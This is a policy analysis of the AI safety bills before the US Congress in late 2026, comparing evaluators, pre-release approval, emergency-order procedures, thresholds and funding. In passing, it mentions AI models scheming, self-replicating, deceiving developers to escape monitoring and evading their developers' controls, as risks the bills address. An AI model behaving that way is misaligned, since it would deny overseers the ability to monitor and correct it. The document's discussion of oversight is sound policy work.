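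## The frontier AI bills before the US Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so oversight in the United States still depends on state laws, older federal statutes and the companies' consent. By the first week of December 2026, however, Congress had three serious bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. Each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who evaluates the models and what a company must do before using or releasing one.

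| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Evaluators | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Government approval | Government tests and safety standards; tests also come before internal use |
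| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator can impose them |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Earlier bills

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* adds that the department would assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan could include licensing, a new agency or nationalisation. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it should draw on test results about scheming, self-replication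 and automated AI development. The bill was therefore an early attempt to gather information before choosing permanent rules, though testing would be compulsory from the start.

Other legislators wanted to stop the states from regulating AI at all. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that in June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee tried to make states accept a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation in return for federal broadband money. The moratorium did not become law, but preemption (federal law overriding state law) has been part of the bargaining ever since.

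A year later Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of almost 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors intended it to replace the California, New York and Illinois laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft improved on the state laws by requiring companies to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. It also found a gap, since companies would not have to report a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring.

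The draft's critics mostly objected to the exchange. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It restored the duty to report deception and narrowed the preemption to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. But the bill would have barred the independent tests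 that Massachusetts was considering, and the sponsors' summary listed the three existing state laws as the bill's targets.

Trahan's later revision dropped the preemption of stronger state laws, and the bill lost its Republican sponsors. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, according to Hashim and colleagues, but he has not formally signed on to the new bill. The revision keeps the verification organizations and the power to block a model.

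### What the July FRONTIER Act would show the government

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning toward it, and sorts developers into three tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue and spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Public report at release; incident reports |
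| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also a safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, and summaries of risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization |

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. One that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, so it would send no summaries about internal use and no verifier would assess it. Congress could fix this by requiring a company to pass only one of the tests.

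Another weakness of the thresholds is that the regulator, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise them, but only Congress could lower them as training methods improve.

Within those limits, the government would learn a good deal. This example assumes that the imagined company from earlier sections is very large and that the bill is fully in force in 2027. The government gets no notice of the training run the company commits to in March, because registration covers owners and contacts, not training plans. In May a test shows a jump in hacking skill. If the verifier decides on 14 May that this invalidates its earlier assessment, it must tell the regulator by 21 May. Employees start using the model on 12 July, but the regulator may not learn of this until the next quarterly summary, as late as October. When the company discovers the theft of its weights on 8 November,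 it has 72 hours to report it.

The bill's security duties are less specific. The framework must describe how the company keeps unreleased weights from being changed or taken, and the regulator has 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The bill does not require protection against a particular kind of attacker, whereas RAND's security levels would.

Verifiers have stronger rights than the auditors under the White House accord. They see unredacted records, talk to staff, and cover internal models as well as released ones. They report at least every six months, and the regulator receives each report when the company does, so the company cannot have it softened first. The regulator can also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as engineers repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat.

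But the company chooses its own verifier, which was the central fault of the old Gujarat system. The verifier is also immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this text, verifiers would be held accountable mostly by the threat of losing their licence, and revoking it after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

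Verifiers judge a company's precautions acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths, would pass if its medical uses were expected to save 200 lives. A verifier that is good at finding security flaws may not know how to estimate the number of lives saved, and the company, as its client, has a strong incentive to supply a high estimate.

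### An emergency order, step by step

The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to frontier developers of any size, restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Suppose the verifier concludes on 14 May that the imagined company's model is dangerous enough to justify an order. In the table, the company asks for a hearing and both sides use nearly all the time they are allowed.

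| Date in 2027 | What happens | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | |
| 17 May | It refers the matter to the secretary | 72 hours |
| 18 May | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| 28 May | The company applies for a hearing | 10 days after the order |
| 27 June | The secretary decides the case | 30 days after the application |
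| 1 July | The secretary issues a final order, and the company sues the same day | Before the provisional order lapses on 2 July |
| 11 July | The court has a timetable for the case | 10 days after the company sues |
| 29 September | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it | 90 days |

The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order is issued. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgment, while a final order requires a written finding and the facts that support it. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding.

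At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. However, the secretary also decides the outcome and may appoint the officer who runs the hearing. The company can get independent review only after the final order, by suing in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appealing. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Judges can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, which is harder for the company to show than that the secretary was probably wrong.

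In this example the company waits 44 days to reach a court, except to claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The government's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a similar episode could begin and end before a judge could examine it. The company would still be better off than Anthropic was in June, because it would see the evidence and know what would end the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days.

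The deadlines also put pressure on the government. If the secretary failed to rule on the hearing by 2 July, the provisional order would lapse, and the secretary could not issue another one on the same facts. This protects companies from indefinitely renewed temporary orders, but it could also end the restrictions on a dangerous model because an understaffed department missed a deadline.

A company could not avoid an order by retraining the model, because unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions and any later model trained in substantial part on the model's output. The penalty for violating the order would be up to $10 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might choose to pay, but anyone who wilfully violated the order would also risk ten years in prison.

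"Imminent" is the hardest term to apply. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this includes any such risk that exists today, even if nobody expects a disaster for years. That would cover the slow-building dangers that worry people most, but it would also let the secretary act against almost any very capable model. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly. Until one did, use of the power would probably depend on how cautious the secretary was.

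The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause appears to respond to the June letter to Anthropic. A company could go straight to court over an order issued outside the procedure. But if the government gave a different reason for the order, such as keeping a technology from foreigners, the court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the motive.

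### The MONITOR Act and approval before release

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The bill relies on independent verification organizations and would also require a company to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does without a statute.

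Under an emergency-order system, a model stays in use until an official acts, so dangerous models remain available if the regulator hesitates. Licensing requires approval first, so hesitation keeps safe models off the market instead. Licensing is therefore a sensible protection against the kind of hesitation that Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors showed. It also delays every harmless model somewhat, and the delay will grow if the regulator has too few staff.

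Licensing also gives officials more opportunities to favour a company, since they decide on every release, not only in emergencies. A statute could limit this with the deadlines, written reasons and appeals that De Mooy found missing from the current review.

Like the current review, approval before release does not cover models that a company never releases. A company that was refused a licence could also keep using the model to develop its successor. Oversight of internal models would depend more on the verifiers' access than on the licence.

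### The SAFE AI Act and limits on the pace of progress

Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

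Testing before internal use would close the largest gap in the current American system. Government testers would get access to a model like Anthropic's Model 2 before most of the company's own staff. But it is hard to define when "use" begins, because companies change their models constantly and researchers work with unfinished versions during training. Requiring a new test for every update would delay ordinary research, while testing only major versions would let a company avoid testing by making large changes in small steps.

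The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim such as Hugging Face could sue without waiting for a regulator to act. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful even where officials can't see what they are doing, but it doesn't help with a disaster that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue.

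The most unusual part would let CAISI require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

Suppose CAISI had used such a bound to limit Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier pace of improvement. METR's central estimate of 1.9 would put the company well over the limit, but one of METR's alternative analyses gave only 1.1. The company could defend the lower figure in court, and it would have a new reason to choose tests on which its models improved slowly. A limit on training computation would be much easier to check. However, METR was confident that growth in computation did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so that limit might not have prevented it.

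Requiring human oversight seems more practical. CAISI could insist, for instance, that a person approve each change to a training run, and embedded evaluators could check whether people were reviewing the changes or just clicking through hundreds an hour. AI could still do most of the work, but people would be able to notice a problem and halt the run.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The bill's advantage is that nobody has to decide the right speed for that research in advance. It would not slow the research, but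 CAISI would need such measurements before it could enforce a limit.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of it would take effect only 18 months after signing, although emergency orders would be available almost at once. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most provisions would take effect in September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the limits on automated research could come too late to control its development.

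Some delay is unavoidable, because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards. Reports need much less preparation. The July FRONTIER Act gives the regulator 180 days to open a channel for incident reports, but it too would let the secretary issue orders before the government receives most of the information. Very large companies would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the regulator licensed the first suitable one. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would depend on incident reports, tips and the companies themselves to know which model to stop. Congress could reduce this problem by making the reports on internal use start first.

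### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's blueprint for federal law combines a CAISI check on frontier releases, assessments by private bodies, and liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises three objections. First, the strength of the check depends on CAISI's ability to keep up with every release. Second, there is no industry of private assessors yet, and with roughly five frontier companies, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently. Third, liability would give the other duties their force, but the blueprint treats it as a single principle without a workable standard.

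The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes the opposite case, arguing that paying CAISI to run the tests would not be enough, because nobody has invented adequate ones, and that a licensed market would draw money and talent into inventing them. Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different periods. Competition may well produce better tests over several years. For the next year or two, five or six companies are few enough for one public team to test, which would also avoid the conflict of interest in testing a paying client.

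In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. An Anthropic spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a robust security programme (New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026)). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state laws.

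Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company promised a revision within days.

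Anthropic's proposal is closer to the FRONTIER Act than the anger suggests. The July version of the Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, requires an imminent risk, and closes off other federal powers. But its list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons. Its verifiers need a licence, whereas evaluators under Anthropic's proposal would only register with the Commerce Department.

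Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both give the evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but Anthropic's period starts when the evaluator completes the assessment, while the FRONTIER Act's starts when the evaluator concludes that the danger exists. If an evaluator reached that conclusion on 10 May and finished the assessment on 30 June, it would have to report by 13 May under the FRONTIER Act but could wait until 3 July under Anthropic's draft.

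Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping the government's powers narrow after what happened to it in June, though broader powers could indeed be abused. Hashim's better argument is that a weak law could use up the current political demand for regulation and prevent a stronger law for years.

### Money and staff for the regulator

All these proposals need a public body with more staff than CAISI has. CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year, and the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million and salaries above the normal federal scale (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). An authorisation only permits funding, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in a separate law.

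If each of the 60 evaluators estimated earlier for six companies cost $400,000 a year, including salary, computing and security, the total would be $24 million, well over CAISI's whole appropriation. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would need to employ a similar team. The FRONTIER Act shifts much of the cost to the companies that hire verifiers, but the regulator still has to license the verifiers, read their reports and recognise a bad one. The July text provides no money for that work, and the fees it charges companies pay only for the registration system.

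The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls CAISI's funding precarious and notes reports that its parent agency's offices are "crumbling", but credits the centre with consistently rigorous evaluations. Members of both parties have introduced bills to establish CAISI in law. A statute would make it harder to abolish the centre or to push it aside, as the White House did in the spring, but a president could still choose its leaders.

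### Prospects after the elections

All pending bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democratic control should help three bills that Democrats lead. But Trump still opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The sponsors therefore need many Republican votes unless Trump changes his mind.

The three bills have one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act. The July FRONTIER Act had three, which suggests that they backed it partly because it would have preempted state laws. Trahan could try to win them back by offering some preemption again, but many safety groups and states that have already passed laws would object. A possible compromise is to override a state rule only where a federal duty at least as strict is already in force.

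Before the elections, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the last weeks of the old Congress (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). One candidate was a proposal from the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but in October a deal seemed far off. With a month left, there is little time to pass any of these bills.

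The power to stop a model has the broadest support. All three bills include it, Anthropic's draft has a narrow version, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles most technology bills, said in October that models that "go rogue" should have a kill switch. A short law with only that power might be the easiest to pass, but the commerce secretary would have to decide when to use the power based on whatever information the companies chose to share.
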